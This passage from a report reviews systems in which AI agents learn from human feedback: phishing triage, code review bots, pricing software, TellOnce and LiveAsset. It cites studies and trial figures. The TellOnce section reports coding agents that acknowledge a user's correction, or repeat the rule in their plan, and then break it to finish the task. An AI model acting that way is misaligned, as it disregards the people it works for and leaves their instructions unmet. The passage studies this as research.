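When new feedback conflicts with earlier feedback on a similar email, the software won't turn it into a lesson. The analyst receives a message about the conflict and can look up the earlier entry. They can then rewrite the new feedback, or an administrator can reject the old lesson. Until one of them acts, the old lesson still applies.

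This stops a new analyst from accidentally undoing an established lesson, but it favours the earlier lesson. Suppose an analyst teaches the agent that genuine payroll notices come only from one provider, and the company then switches to another. A colleague who correctly marks the new provider's notice as genuine may run into a conflict with the outdated lesson. The check also depends on somebody submitting contradictory feedback, so a bad lesson that nobody contradicts can stay in use indefinitely.

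### What the phishing trial measured

Microsoft claimed in its announcement that the agent uses feedback to continuously improve its accuracy. The agent's performance page shows daily activity, the average time to handle an alert and the computing capacity used, but none of these measures whether the lessons led to better verdicts.

The main published evidence about the agent is Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). Bono, who works for Microsoft, asked 167 outside security analysts to sort 25 emails each. One group worked without the agent, another saw its verdicts and explanations, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing an agent was involved. With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their accuracy improved by up to 77% on a score that combines missed threats and false alarms. Both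 figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts check only the emails it flags.

The trial tested one fixed version of the agent, and nobody taught it anything, so the results don't measure learning. Microsoft could measure it by running two copies of the agent on the same later emails, one with the analysts' lessons and one without, and having experts decide which verdicts were right.

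The trial is more informative about how well analysts would correct the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two in each set: a harmless email marked as malicious and a malicious email marked as harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, while those who worked without the agent missed 17% of the same emails. The two groups misjudged the harmless emails that the agent had wrongly flagged about equally often, at 54% and 48%.

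Analysts also overruled the agent when it was right. They rejected 12% of its correct "malicious" verdicts and 14% of its correct "not malicious" ones. Each set contained 23 correct verdicts and only two wrong ones, so by these percentages analysts made about three mistaken overrides for every justified one. Among the five emails that the agent flagged, about half of the overrides were justified.

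Real analysts may do better than the people in the trial, who didn't know the company whose emails they were reading, were paid partly for speed, and didn't have to explain their decisions. Still, if Microsoft had turned every override in the trial into a lesson, most of the lessons would have been wrong, which is a good argument for making teaching a separate step from overriding.

Another problem is that most corrections will probably concern false alarms, because the product closes emails that it judges harmless and analysts spend their time on the ones it flags. Bono supports this arrangement, since analysts who can see a "not malicious" verdict tend to agree with it anyway. But most lessons will then probably make the agent more willing to clear an email. When the agent lets a real attack through, it gets a lesson only if somebody discovers the attack in another way. A company could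 reduce this bias by giving analysts a random sample of cleared emails without showing them the verdict.

### Overrides at three levels

*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates prices for a state-owned tourism company with seven scenic areas. Almost all orders arrive as screenshots of chat messages. Operators can show which part of the system failed without writing anything.

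A language model reads the message and extracts the dates, the group size and the attractions. Ordinary software then works out which ticket packages could cover those attractions and which pricing policies are valid for the dates and the customer. Each policy is a tree in which every branch adds a condition, such as a minimum group size, and every complete path ends in one price. The language model chooses the path, and ordinary software does all the arithmetic.

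Suppose a group of 30 books a cable car and a boat trip, and the price looks wrong. An operator can correct it in several places:

| Override | What the operator changes | In this example | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | The path within a policy | The group qualifies for a group discount | 14.8% of 2,598 priced items didn't match the recorded price |
| L2 | The policy | An autumn policy applies instead of the standard one | 5.7% of the 1,892 orders with no L3 change |
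| L3-a | The list of attractions | The group has dropped the boat trip | 47.9% of 3,842 orders |
| L3-b | The ticket package | The company sells both attractions as one ticket | 2.8% of 3,842 orders |

This is a third way to solve the assignment problem. Airbnb asks its staff which part failed and Databricks has software work it out, but here the operator identifies the part just by correcting the price. This method works only because the system breaks each decision into separate choices with a limited set of options. It wouldn't work for correcting the tone of a refund letter.

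The level shows where the operator fixed the problem, which may not be where it began. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the L1 mismatches to two causes. Some discounts require proof that isn't in the order, such as a military identity card, so the model had no way to choose the right path. In other cases the software garbled the screenshot's text, so the fault occurred before the model looked at any policy.

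The 47.9% figure is even easier to misinterpret. Coordinators often leave attractions out of an order or change them afterwards, which Zhang and colleagues say is normal for the business and not a system error. But the operator makes the same L3-a override whether the model misread the message or the customer changed the plan. Training a model on these overrides without separating the two cases would reward it for listing attractions that the message never mentioned. An extra "customer changed the plan" button would remove much of the confusion.

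The company records the model's output alongside the version the operator confirmed, and uses these records to improve the model's instructions. Zhang and colleagues also mention periodic fine-tuning on the logs, so the system may change the model's weights too. They report that the order team shrank from between 15 and 20 people to three, and that the time per order fell from about ten minutes to two or three. These are effects of the whole system, and Zhang and colleagues do not compare its accuracy before and after it learned from overrides.

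### Whose correction counts

In the pricing system, an operator's override sets the price of one order and doesn't change the pricing policy. Managers check the trees and publish them. If operators keep giving the group discount to groups that are slightly too small, the logs will record this, but the policy will stay the same until a manager changes it. The separation isn't perfect, because adjusting instructions or weights to match the operators' choices could lead the system to give the same discounts.

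In Knowledge Assistant, one person's correction can change the answers that everyone receives. Databricks' *Use Knowledge Assistant to create a high-quality chatbot over your documents* tells companies to give their experts the "Can Manage" permission, which also lets them edit the chatbot's configuration and decide who else has access. Any guideline an expert saves takes effect immediately, without a second person's approval. By granting this permission, the company therefore decides in advance whose preferences count as the organisation's.

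A large part of the appeal of stored corrections is that users can share them. Databricks points out that an agent can learn a way of working from one user and immediately apply it for another, but mistakes spread the same way. Its researchers have seen agents cite incorrect notebooks from earlier runs, then reuse the results with even more confidence. They therefore recommend recording where each memory came from and rechecking it periodically. They also distinguish personal memories, which should stay private, from shared knowledge such as business rules. A correction doesn't always show which kind it is. For example, an expert who asks for shorter answers may be expressing a personal taste or a company standard.

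Microsoft's process includes an approval step, but the analyst who wrote the feedback can also approve the lesson. The preview helps the analyst notice when the agent has misunderstood them, but not when they are mistaken themselves, because the lesson will then match what they intended.

One advantage of written lessons over preference pairs is that they can leave out some of a reviewer's habits. In the cracked lamp case, a lesson based only on the reviewer's written reason would leave out the skipped photograph, but it would still include her unsupported belief that the lamp had arrived damaged.

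Snowflake, another data company, has published a pattern that involves a second person. In the demonstration in *Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, a user asks a sales agent how many orders the company received in 2025. The agent answers 11,450 because it has counted test orders, but the correct number is 10,891. The user clicks thumbs-down and writes, "Order count looks too high."

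A language model reads this comment together with the log of the agent's work. It flags the test orders as a possible cause but, instead of writing a rule, sends a question to a domain owner, the person responsible for that area of the business. The question is whether the count should exclude certain sales channels. The owner replies that orders in the "INTERNAL" channel are tests and that the agent should exclude them from all metrics. The software stores this as a lesson. When a different user asks about the first half of 2026, the agent gives the correct number, 5,451, instead of 5,734.

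The user knew that the number looked wrong but not why, and the model was not allowed to act on its guess. The owner supplied the rule and applied it to every metric, although the complaint was about one order count. An owner can also settle conflicts between lessons on their merits, whereas Microsoft's software leaves the older lesson in force. If both lessons are right, as when the sales team reports revenue after refunds and another team reports it before refunds, the owner can keep both and limit each one to its team.

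In Snowflake's test, three approved lessons raised accuracy on 33 new questions from 48% to 100%. The lessons supplied the three business rules that Snowflake had left out when it built the agent, so a large gain was likely. The questions the agent got right without the lessons presumably didn't depend on those rules. It still answered them correctly with the lessons, which is weak but useful evidence that it didn't apply the lessons too widely. A harder question would be how many test orders the company placed last month, since an agent that excludes test orders from all metrics might answer zero.

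Approval also takes time, and Snowflake does not report how much. A correction has no effect until the owner approves it, so the agent may repeat the mistake in the meantime. The owner has to understand a case that somebody else handled, and a popular agent could produce more drafts than one person can read carefully. Owners may then approve plausible drafts out of habit, as Bono's analysts tended to accept the agent's "not malicious" verdicts. Asking the owner an open question partly guards against this, because answering takes more thought than clicking "approve". Even a good lesson may have no effect, because models often fail to follow retrieved feedback.

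The value of an owner's approval also depends on what the lesson is about. The start of the financial year and the preferred version of SQL are conventions, so the right person can settle them by deciding. Many of the house rules that code-review tools draw from developers' replies are also conventions. But whether an email is harmless or a lamp arrived cracked is a question of fact, which seniority can't settle. For these lessons, the approver needs to see evidence, such as what happened when someone opened the email's link in a secure test environment.

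## Code review: developers' replies turned into rules

In code review, the agent checks the developer's work rather than the reverse, and the developer decides whether the agent is right. Cursor, which makes programming software, offers an agent called Bugbot that reads pull requests and comments on possible bugs. Developers can correct Bugbot by rejecting a comment or replying to say what is wrong with it. In April 2026 Cursor announced that Bugbot could turn these corrections into separate learned rules for each repository (the store of one project's code). The rules don't change the model's weights, whereas Cursor's training of its coding model, Composer, does.

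### From a reply to a rule

Cursor's Michael Zhao writes in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot uses three main signals: reactions such as downvotes, written replies, and human reviewers' comments pointing out problems that Bugbot missed. Without the third signal, Bugbot would mostly learn to comment less.

Suppose Bugbot comments that a payment request should try again if it fails. The developer replies, "The gateway already retries. A second retry here could charge the customer twice." Bugbot might draft this candidate rule, using the three fields listed in Cursor's *Bugbot*, the product's documentation:

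| Field | Candidate rule |
|---|---|
| Name | No extra retries for payments |
| Rule content | Do not suggest retrying failed payment requests. The gateway already retries them, and another retry could charge the customer twice. |
| Scoped paths | src/payments/** |

The last field limits the rule to files in the payments folder. If the field is empty, the rule applies to the whole repository. This limit may be too narrow, since code elsewhere could also take payments, for example when a subscription renews.

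The candidate rule doesn't affect reviews at first. Bugbot evaluates it against new pull requests and can activate it as supporting signals accumulate, such as when other developers reject similar comments. If an active rule starts to attract consistently negative feedback, Bugbot can disable it. Developers can also edit or delete rules. Zhao gives no threshold for activating or disabling a rule.

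A developer can write "@cursor remember" followed by a fact, and Bugbot saves the fact as a learned rule for future reviews. This shortcut is convenient for conventions that everyone accepts, but it lets one person's mistaken belief become a rule without signals from anyone else.

By the time of Zhao's post, more than 110,000 repositories had enabled learning and Bugbot had generated more than 44,000 rules. That is about 0.4 rules per repository, so about 60% or more of the repositories had none. The number of repositories with learning enabled is therefore a poor measure of how widely teams use learned rules.

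### The rise in the resolution rate

Cursor's main measure is the resolution rate, the share of the bugs Bugbot reports that developers fix before the pull request merges into the main code. A language model compares Bugbot's comments with the final code to decide which bugs the developer fixed. In a post announcing learned rules, Zhao reports that the rate rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78.13%, so a reader could easily credit the rules with the improvement.

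The dates don't support this. Kaplan (2026), in *Building a better Bugbot*, reported a rate of over 70% on 15 January. Cursor's release note for the new feature, *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, is dated 8 April, so at least 18 of the 26 percentage points came almost three months before the release. Kaplan attributes the improvement to 40 experiments on models, prompts and tools, and says the largest gains came from a redesign that let Bugbot choose which parts of the code to investigate.

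Learned rules were in beta before April, so they could have contributed to the last eight points. But Zhao writes that offline experiments alone had driven the improvements up to then. The April figure also covers only public repositories, a restriction Kaplan doesn't mention for the earlier figures, so part of the difference may come from the choice of repositories. Cursor could measure the effect of the rules by switching them off for a random half of the pull requests in each repository, but neither post reports such a test.

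### Wrong comments and busy developers

Zhao treats the unresolved 48% in July 2025 as false positives. Some probably were, but a developer might also leave a real bug alone because of a deadline, because the fix belongs in another pull request, or because another team owns the code. Kaplan reports that Cursor checked the language model's decisions with the developers of its own pull requests and found nearly all correct. This is good evidence that the model correctly identifies whether a bug was fixed, but it doesn't explain why other bugs weren't.

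A fix doesn't prove that the comment was right. Cursor lets some organisations set Bugbot's check to fail until reported issues are resolved. A developer who can't merge until the check passes may find it quicker to change harmless code than to argue.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), a study of 54,791 comments from coding agents, counts a comment as resolved only when someone on the project marks the discussion as resolved. If a developer fixes the bug but leaves the discussion open, the comment would count as resolved under Cursor's measure but not under this one, so the rates aren't comparable.

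The distinction between wrong and inconvenient comments matters more once an agent learns from developers' responses. If Bugbot treats inaction as rejection, a correct warning about a fault that takes a week to repair will look worse than a remark about a misspelled name. The rules could then gradually steer Bugbot towards trivial problems. Explicit replies are safer evidence than inaction. In *Bugbot ignores PR description context when reviewing a PR*, a discussion on Cursor's forum, a reply advises a developer to dismiss a mistaken comment as a false positive. A second label for "right, but not now" would help stop busy developers from accidentally teaching Bugbot to ignore real bugs.

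### A rule for every accepted comment

Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe a system at Microsoft in which agents write code and people review it, used on a platform of more than 35 services. Their principle is that every accepted review comment becomes a persistent rule, but in practice the engineer who receives the comment adds a rule only if the same mistake could plausibly recur elsewhere.

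The rules sit in a shared text file that agents load at the start of each session. In one case, a code reviewer noticed that an agent had set up a new internal network client without adding it to a security allowlist. The resulting rule requires an allowlist entry for every new internal client, and it is recorded with its scope, reason, date and the original review comment. The rule also matches an item on a checklist that the agent works through before it submits code. The agent applies this checklist itself, whereas some experimental systems compile rules into checks.

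Over four weeks the file grew from 5 to 18 behavioural rules, along with at least 15 coding standards and a 15-item checklist. Seven of the 18 rules came from human code reviewers, so the results are only partly about human corrections. Of the other rules, four came from automated review tools, four from problems found through proactive analysis, and three from failures in live services.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures" after the team had added the relevant rules. These exposures come from only 11 sessions, because each rule is counted once for every session that remained after it was added. A rule from the first session has ten exposures, and a rule from the fifth has six. A session counts even if the agent had no opportunity to repeat the mistake. For example, a session in which the agent sets up no network client still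 counts as an exposure for forgetting an allowlist entry. Only four sessions involved generating code, and the others included reviewing pull requests and investigating incidents.

The study had no comparison group, and the paper doesn't report how often agents made each mistake before its rule was added. Even without a rule, an agent that makes a mistake in one session out of ten has a 43% chance of avoiding it for eight sessions. Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge the missing comparison and propose giving the same tasks to one agent with the rules and another without them. They also found that only 14% of comments on 36 pull requests were about mechanical errors or style, but without an earlier figure this can't show that reviewers' attention shifted.

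One of the published rules also looks wrong. It concerns conditions of the form "not A, or not B, or not C", which the paper calls always true, and requires "not A, and not B, and not C" instead. The correction makes sense if the options exclude each other. No colour is both red and green, for example, so "not red or not green" is true of every colour. But if a form needs a name, an email address and a postal address, the program should reject it when any of them is missing, and the rule would make the program reject it only when all three are missing. The rule in use may have a narrower scope than the paper's wording. As published, though, it extends a sound correction to cases where it would introduce bugs, and the automatic validation wouldn't catch this because it checks the file's format and required sections.

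### Past discussions instead of rules

Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, gives its code reviewer stored feedback in the form of the original review discussions, so nobody has to decide in advance which general lesson a comment contains. Atlassian's *Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes the process. When a pull request arrives, the software finds the task it belongs to and searches for similar past tasks in the same repository. It then gives the model the code changes and review conversation from a similar task. In one case, an earlier reviewer had pointed out an unused piece of code, and the agent drew on that conversation to flag an unused class in the new pull request. The developer acted on the comment.

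The largest test ran on customers' pull requests for a week in March 2026. In 7,777 reviews where the agent had neither old code nor old conversations, developers changed their code in response to 31.92% of the agent's comments. In 875 reviews where it had both, the rate was 41.90%. Old code alone accounted for about half of the gain. With both, the agent made slightly fewer comments per review, 2.11 against 2.28, but the number that developers acted on rose from about 0.73 to 0.88 per review.

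But the two groups may not have been alike. The second group is so much smaller that it probably contains only reviews for which the software found a similar task, while the control group seems to contain all kinds of reviews. Teams that carefully link their code to tasks may also respond to comments more carefully. A fairer control group would consist of reviews for which the software found a similar task but withheld it.

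Atlassian's smaller tests are inconclusive. In an internal trial, the rate rose from 45.9% to 59.3%, but only 34 reviews received past material. In an offline test, one of 12 comparisons was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which could easily happen by chance.

Atlassian also tried searching other repositories but decided against it, because their file names and frameworks differ and, in two case studies, the wider search either didn't help or made reviews worse. The measured results support this decision only weakly. The share of the agent's comments that matched a human reviewer's rose by about 40% with or without other repositories. The share of human comments that the agent reproduced rose by 7% with the wider search and 34% without it. None of these increases was statistically significant. Searching only one repository makes sense for local conventions, but it means a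 security lesson learned in one project won't carry over to others.

In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) compared an old discussion with a rule derived from it. They built Kleene, a tool that developers at the Japanese company GA technologies run on their own changes before colleagues review them. Kleene turns an old comment into a rule only if a model shown the same code without the comment fails to raise the same issue in up to three attempts. This excludes advice the model would give anyway.

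To compare rules with the original discussions, Asada and colleagues wrote 20 code changes based on five rules. Ten contained a problem that the model should report. The model met the criteria on three without help, eight with the original discussion and all ten with the rule. In five other changes, an exception meant that the model should not demand the usual fix. It wrongly demanded it four times with the discussion and twice with the rule. The tests are too small to show that rules are better, and some were based on the rules' own wording, which favours the rules. Still, the discussion alone provided most of the benefit, and any advantage of rules may lie in stating exceptions.

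Rules can also contain ideas that no reviewer expressed. Asada and colleagues examined 12 rules and found 56 clauses that Kleene's later comments gave as reasons. Reviewers had explicitly stated only two of them. Another 38 added something to a reviewer's remark, and the researchers found no source for the other 16. In one case, a reviewer had suggested limiting the number of IDs in a list. The rule added an explanation about work that grows with each item, and two months later Kleene used this explanation to question a notification inside a loop. The advice was probably useful, and Kleene's records show that the code then changed. But the model had broadened the reviewer's point, and a developer who saw the comment might have assumed that a colleague had approved the broader version.

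### Crowding, contradictions and old conventions

In Kleene's records, 464 rules had at least one chance to be useful over 65 days. Kleene never cited 205 of them (44%), and only 94 (20%) led to a recorded code change. Fifty rules accounted for 62.5% of all citations.

An unused rule may still be a good one. Its situation may not have come up, since a rule against deleting customer records without a backup might matter only once a year. Kleene may also have failed to open the rule, and the logs don't show which happened. If citations had been spread across the rules at random, about 28% of the rules would still have had none. Asada and colleagues also tried to predict which rules would be useful from features such as their length and whether they contained an example. The top half chosen by this method included 53.8% of the rules that later produced a comment, against 49.2% for a random choice,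 and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The systems deal with accumulation in different ways:

| System | Too many rules | Contradictions | Outdated conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugbot | Limits rules by folder and caps their combined length at 100,000 characters | Users edit or delete rules | Disables rules after consistently negative feedback |
| Microsoft's shared file | Engineers merge overlapping rules | The team settles them by reviewing changes to the file | Engineers refine rules but rarely remove them |
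| Atlassian's past discussions | Retrieves only closely similar tasks from the same repository | No specific remedy | No specific remedy |
| Kleene | Merges candidate rules that make the same point, and opens only the rules that seem relevant | No specific remedy | People can delete rules, but of 544 only 37 had gone by the end of the study |

Space for rules isn't yet a serious problem for most teams. Microsoft's rules took up less than 5% of the space available in the model's input, and the average repository is far below Bugbot's cap. If a team exceeds the cap, Bugbot may leave some rules out of a review. It prioritizes rules the team has marked as required, and developers can ask for a list of those it left out.

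Contradictions can appear much sooner. One of Microsoft's early rules required the agent to close every disposable resource after use, and a later one barred it from closing network clients that came from a shared factory. Both corrections were sound, but the first rule lacked an exception. Someone noticed the conflict during a code review, and the team narrowed the first rule.

Bugbot's users find such conflicts harder to spot if they also keep written rules in their repository. In *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a request on Cursor's forum, a user points out that the learned rules are stored in Cursor's dashboard without version history and can contradict the team's own. The user wants Bugbot to propose each rule as a pull request for a person to approve, with links to the comments that produced it. Those links would help a team tell whether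 a rule came from a considered objection or from one developer's irritated downvote.

Outdated rules are hardest to detect when they tell an agent not to comment. Suppose the team with the payment rule switches to a gateway that doesn't retry failed requests. Bugbot should now recommend retries, but the rule suppresses those comments, so developers have nothing to accept or reject. Unless a human reviewer notices a missing retry, the rule may never receive the negative feedback that would disable it. The team could occasionally turn such rules off and run Bugbot in dry-run mode, which records its findings without posting them, to see which comments the rules had been suppressing.

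## Two experiments on whether a correction changes the next task

Researchers have used simulated users, which are language models given set preferences, to compare agents with and without learned rules on the same new tasks. Neither Cursor's posts nor the study of Microsoft's shared rules file makes this comparison. In an early system, PRELUDE, a model guessed a user's preference from their edits, wrote it down and reused it on similar documents. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) reports that this reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. When the agent instead applied one preference to every document, its summaries needed more editing than if it had learned nothing.

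Two systems from 2026, TellOnce and LiveAsset, learn from what users say about an agent's work and check later work against what they learned.

### Agents that see a rule and break it

Zhou and colleagues, who built TellOnce, first measured how often coding agents follow corrections already available to them. In 32 long transcripts of one person's work with coding agents, they found 142 cases where they could match a correction with behaviour that violated it. They turned 19 of these into test tasks, deleted the preference from each request, and wrote 29 checks of whether the agent followed it anyway. The other 123 cases supplied the rules and memories.

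Six models attempted the tasks. With no rules, they satisfied 31.6% of the checks. Mem0, a memory system that retrieved up to five past corrections for each task, raised this to 42.5%. Including all 29 rules in the model's input raised it to 55.0%, and including only the relevant ones raised it to 54.0%. The best result, 70.1%, came from relevant rules with a stated scope and a check on the agent's work.

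The agents failed 45% of the checks even when given every rule. Sometimes an agent acknowledged the correction, or repeated the rule in its plan, but didn't follow it. In other cases it treated the rule as less important than finishing the task. Removing the irrelevant rules made no difference, so distraction can't be the main cause, at least with a list this short.

The exact percentages reflect one person's preferences. Zhou and colleagues chose these preferences because they had caused friction more than once, so agents probably follow an average instruction more often than they followed these ones.

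### From a remark to a checked rule

TellOnce first reads the user's message without the rest of the conversation and flags anything that might be a correction. It then reads the recent conversation to work out what the message refers to, but it must support any rule with exact quotations from the user. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" (reorganise this code without bringing in outside code) produces no rule, because it covers one task. Saying "In this project, do not add new dependencies" once is enough to produce a rule limited to that project.

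The software also compares each correction with the rules it already has. If a user who prefers short answers writes "be detailed this time", the stored preference stays the same, but "from now on, be more detailed" changes it. TellOnce removes a requirement only when the user explicitly withdraws it.

Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions they had written so that the right decision was known. TellOnce made no rule from any of the 48 that concerned a single task, and it held back all 24 that described a lasting preference without making clear when it applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should have become rules, and two judges agreed that it had kept the full meaning of 105. About one lasting correction in eight was therefore lost or distorted, even though the researchers had controlled the wording. Real corrections are messier, and in 16 cases from real logs,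 TellOnce chose the right kind of update 15 times but both the right update and the right existing rule only 13 times.

TellOnce tests each new check on three to nine invented cases before switching it on. A second model call receives the rule, the check and the cases, but not the expected answers, and labels the cases itself. TellOnce rejects the check if any label differs from the expected answer. The software then runs the check on every case and again requires every result to match. A rejected check gets up to three rounds of revision.

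Without a working check, a clear rule serves only as guidance, while an ambiguous rule stays inactive and isn't shown to the agent. TellOnce tries again to build a check for both kinds of rule during its next two updates and once more when learning ends.

This procedure can catch a check that doesn't match its rule, but it is much less likely to reveal that the rule itself misstates what the user wanted, because the test cases come from the rule. In the main experiments, GPT-6 Luna wrote the rules, drafted the checks and reviewed them, so a single misunderstanding could pass every stage. Many rules also end up without a check. In a separate test of 31 rules, TellOnce correctly declined to build checks for 19 that couldn't be checked from the available evidence. Only eight of the other 12 got a check that passed all its test cases.

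During a task, TellOnce can check the agent before it acts, after it changes a file and before it sends its reply. It can block an action, but after a file change it can only ask for a revision. It asks for at most three revisions per user message, and the agent can appeal a judgement by presenting evidence. When there is too little evidence to decide, TellOnce lets the work through. The agent also receives a standing reminder that the user's current instructions take priority over learned rules.

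### TellOnce on new tasks

The main experiments used three simulated users, each with a hidden profile of preferences, conditions and exceptions. During a learning phase, the user could give one correction after each question. Zhou and colleagues then froze the stored rules and gave the agent different tasks with no further corrections. One set of tasks, from ClawArena, has 474 test questions about workspaces where information changes as the agent works. The other, from MemoryArena, has 415 test questions about planning group travel.

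The violation rate in the table is the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one preference that applied. The task score is the share it got right by the benchmark's own standard. PGMem is the memory system whose violation rate came closest to TellOnce's.

| Tasks and model | Violations, no memory | Violations, PGMem | Violations, TellOnce | Task score, no memory | Task score, TellOnce |
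|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 34.7% | 77.4 | 77.2 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% | 77.8 | 78.5 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 68.8% | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 13.6% | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 12.6% | 93.3 | 91.7 |
| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 14.5% | 53.7 | 53.4 |

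TellOnce had the lowest violation rate in every row, though with GPT-5.6 Sol on travel, its lead over PGMem is smaller than the variation among the three users. Most of the reductions are large enough to be good evidence that lessons from one set of tasks changed the agent's behaviour on another.

The checks mattered much more on ClawArena than on travel. When the agents received the same relevant rules as plain text without checks, they broke a preference on 49.8%, 55.5% and 84.7% of ClawArena questions. The full system lowered each figure by 15 or 16 points. On travel, the text alone brought violations down to between 14% and 17%, and the full system lowered them by at most another 2.7 points. An organisation could reasonably start with written rules and add checks for the ones its agent keeps breaking.

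The violation rate doesn't count cases where the agent applied a rule that wasn't relevant. This mistake would show up only if it made the answer bad enough to lower the task score. The score was lower with TellOnce in five of the six rows, by at most 1.6 points, so there is no sign of serious damage. But agents without memory broke some preference on nearly every ClawArena question, so at least one preference applied to almost every question. An agent that followed its rules indiscriminately would do well on such a test.

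GPT-6 Luna also wrote the users' corrections, ran TellOnce's checks and scored the final violations. It scored against the hidden profiles, not the learned rules, so satisfying a mistaken rule didn't improve an agent's score. But TellOnce's agents could revise their work after the model that would later score it flagged problems, and PGMem's agents got no such feedback. Zhou and colleagues didn't equalise computation, so TellOnce may also have used more.

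Gains were much smaller when the feedback was about doing the task correctly rather than personal preference, possibly because a preference such as "delete temporary files" applies to many projects, while the lesson from one bug may never be useful again. TellOnce learned from 60 coding tasks in which a simulated user clarified requirements and pointed out problems. On 49 new tasks, its first attempts scored 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 36.4 without memory, and 38.6 with Sol, compared with 37.0. First attempts best show the effect of earlier feedback because the user hasn't yet commented on the new task. After further conversation, TellOnce's lead was 0.6 points with Luna and 5.4 with Sol.

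Selection also gets harder as the collection of rules grows. TellOnce selected 93.3% of the relevant rules from a collection of 47, but only 80.0% from a collection of 497. The share of its selections that were relevant fell from 84.8% to 70.2%. A collection of 497 rules is a realistic size, since Kleene's, from a single group of companies, is larger.

### LiveAsset and complaints without a request

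TellOnce works best when users say what they want, but they often don't. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 331 corrective or clarifying messages from SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions. In 135 of them (41%), the user named a problem without saying what the result should be. Such messages contain little that a system can use if it has to quote the user's requirement.

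LiveAsset, developed at Fudan University and the computer maker Lenovo, stores each correction with the agent's work before and after it. A model then compares the two versions to find the requirement the agent had missed. In the paper's example, an agent is drafting a review of a hair styler, and the user asks how the product helps on busy mornings. The revised draft explains that drying and styling together removes a step from the routine. LiveAsset infers that a review should connect features to the user's routine. The user then objects to a claim about time saved because they have never timed it. LiveAsset keeps the first requirement and adds a second, which is to leave a placeholder wherever the timing is unknown.

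Each entry has three parts: an explanation of the context and why the user cares, a list of requirements, and facts the user has supplied. Liu and colleagues describe the aim with two functions. For a request q and the agent's work y, αⱼ(q, y) is 1 if expectation j applies, and βⱼ(q, y) is 1 if the work meets it. The agent should ensure that

αⱼ(q, y) = 1 ⇒ βⱼ(q, y) = 1

for every expectation j. LiveAsset uses the explanation to estimate α, and the requirements and facts to estimate β.

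Later, the user asks for a 30-second review of the same product, and the agent's draft includes the sentence "I save 10 min." The expectation applies because the explanation concerns personal claims in reviews. The stored fact is that the user hasn't timed the styler, so the draft fails and the checker requires the placeholder. The new request didn't mention timing, so the expectation became relevant only because of what the agent wrote. This is why α depends on the work as well as the request.

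LiveAsset repeats these checks after each revision, and stops when all the requirements and facts are met or when a revision doesn't increase the number met. It checks the work only after the agent's tools have taken effect, so it can fix a review before the user sees it, but it can't prevent the agent from issuing a refund. TellOnce can block an action beforehand, which makes it the safer design for agents that handle money or send messages.

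### One correction through both systems

One of the corrections in the TellOnce paper is "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Suppose the agent responds by deleting three debug files and a short script that reproduces the bug, and the developer accepts the result without noticing that the script is missing.

In the developer's correction, "again" suggests a lasting complaint, and "before stopping" shows when to act. TellOnce's rule is to remove, before finishing, any temporary or debug files introduced during the task. The rule applies whenever a task may create files, and a check inspects the workspace at the end. The developer never mentioned the reproduction script, so it doesn't affect the rule's wording.

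LiveAsset would also compare the folder before and after. It might record the explanation that the developer wants only finished work in the folder, and the requirement that no debugging leftovers remain. Because the script disappeared from the version the developer accepted, LiveAsset might count it as a leftover too. Liu and colleagues' method looks for the purpose behind such changes and ignores incidental steps, but a plausible purpose can still be wrong. Preference pairs carry the same risk, as with the photograph the reviewer skipped in the lamp case.

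The developer next asks for a debug log to attach to a bug report. This task creates a file, so TellOnce's condition still holds, and the agent has to rely on the reminder that current instructions come first. LiveAsset's checker can use the explanation to determine that the requirement doesn't apply, because the log is the finished work. In a third task, the developer might need the reproduction script as a test, and the same explanation could lead the agent to delete it. In these examples, an explanation helps the agent judge scope better, but only if the inferred purpose is correct.

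### Replay: the same request again

A replay test gives the agent the original request again, from the original starting point, and checks whether it now meets the requirements that the user revealed the first time. Liu and colleagues used research and reporting tasks from π-Bench, shopping and travel recommendations from PERMA, and online ordering and booking from Vita. Each cell below gives two satisfaction scores, first for GPT-6 Luna and then for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The satisfaction score is the average share of revealed requirements that the agent met.

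| Replay test | No past interactions | Whole history in the input | TellOnce | LiveAsset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π-Bench | 0.218 / 0.321 | 0.801 / 0.827 | 0.738 / 0.806 | 0.925 / 0.921 |
| PERMA | 0.132 / 0.108 | 0.881 / 0.885 | 0.882 / 0.848 | 0.954 / 0.943 |
| Vita | 0.228 / 0.378 | 0.789 / 0.761 | 0.728 / 0.928 | 0.898 / 0.972 |

The second column of scores supports Zhou and colleagues' finding that agents often disregard corrections they can see. The agent had the full record of the user's corrections to the same task, yet it still missed between 12% and 24% of the requirements. LiveAsset cut this miss rate by roughly half or more in every row, but following more requirements didn't always mean completing more tasks. On PERMA, agents with the whole history completed 93% and 99% of tasks, compared with 86% and 89% with LiveAsset.

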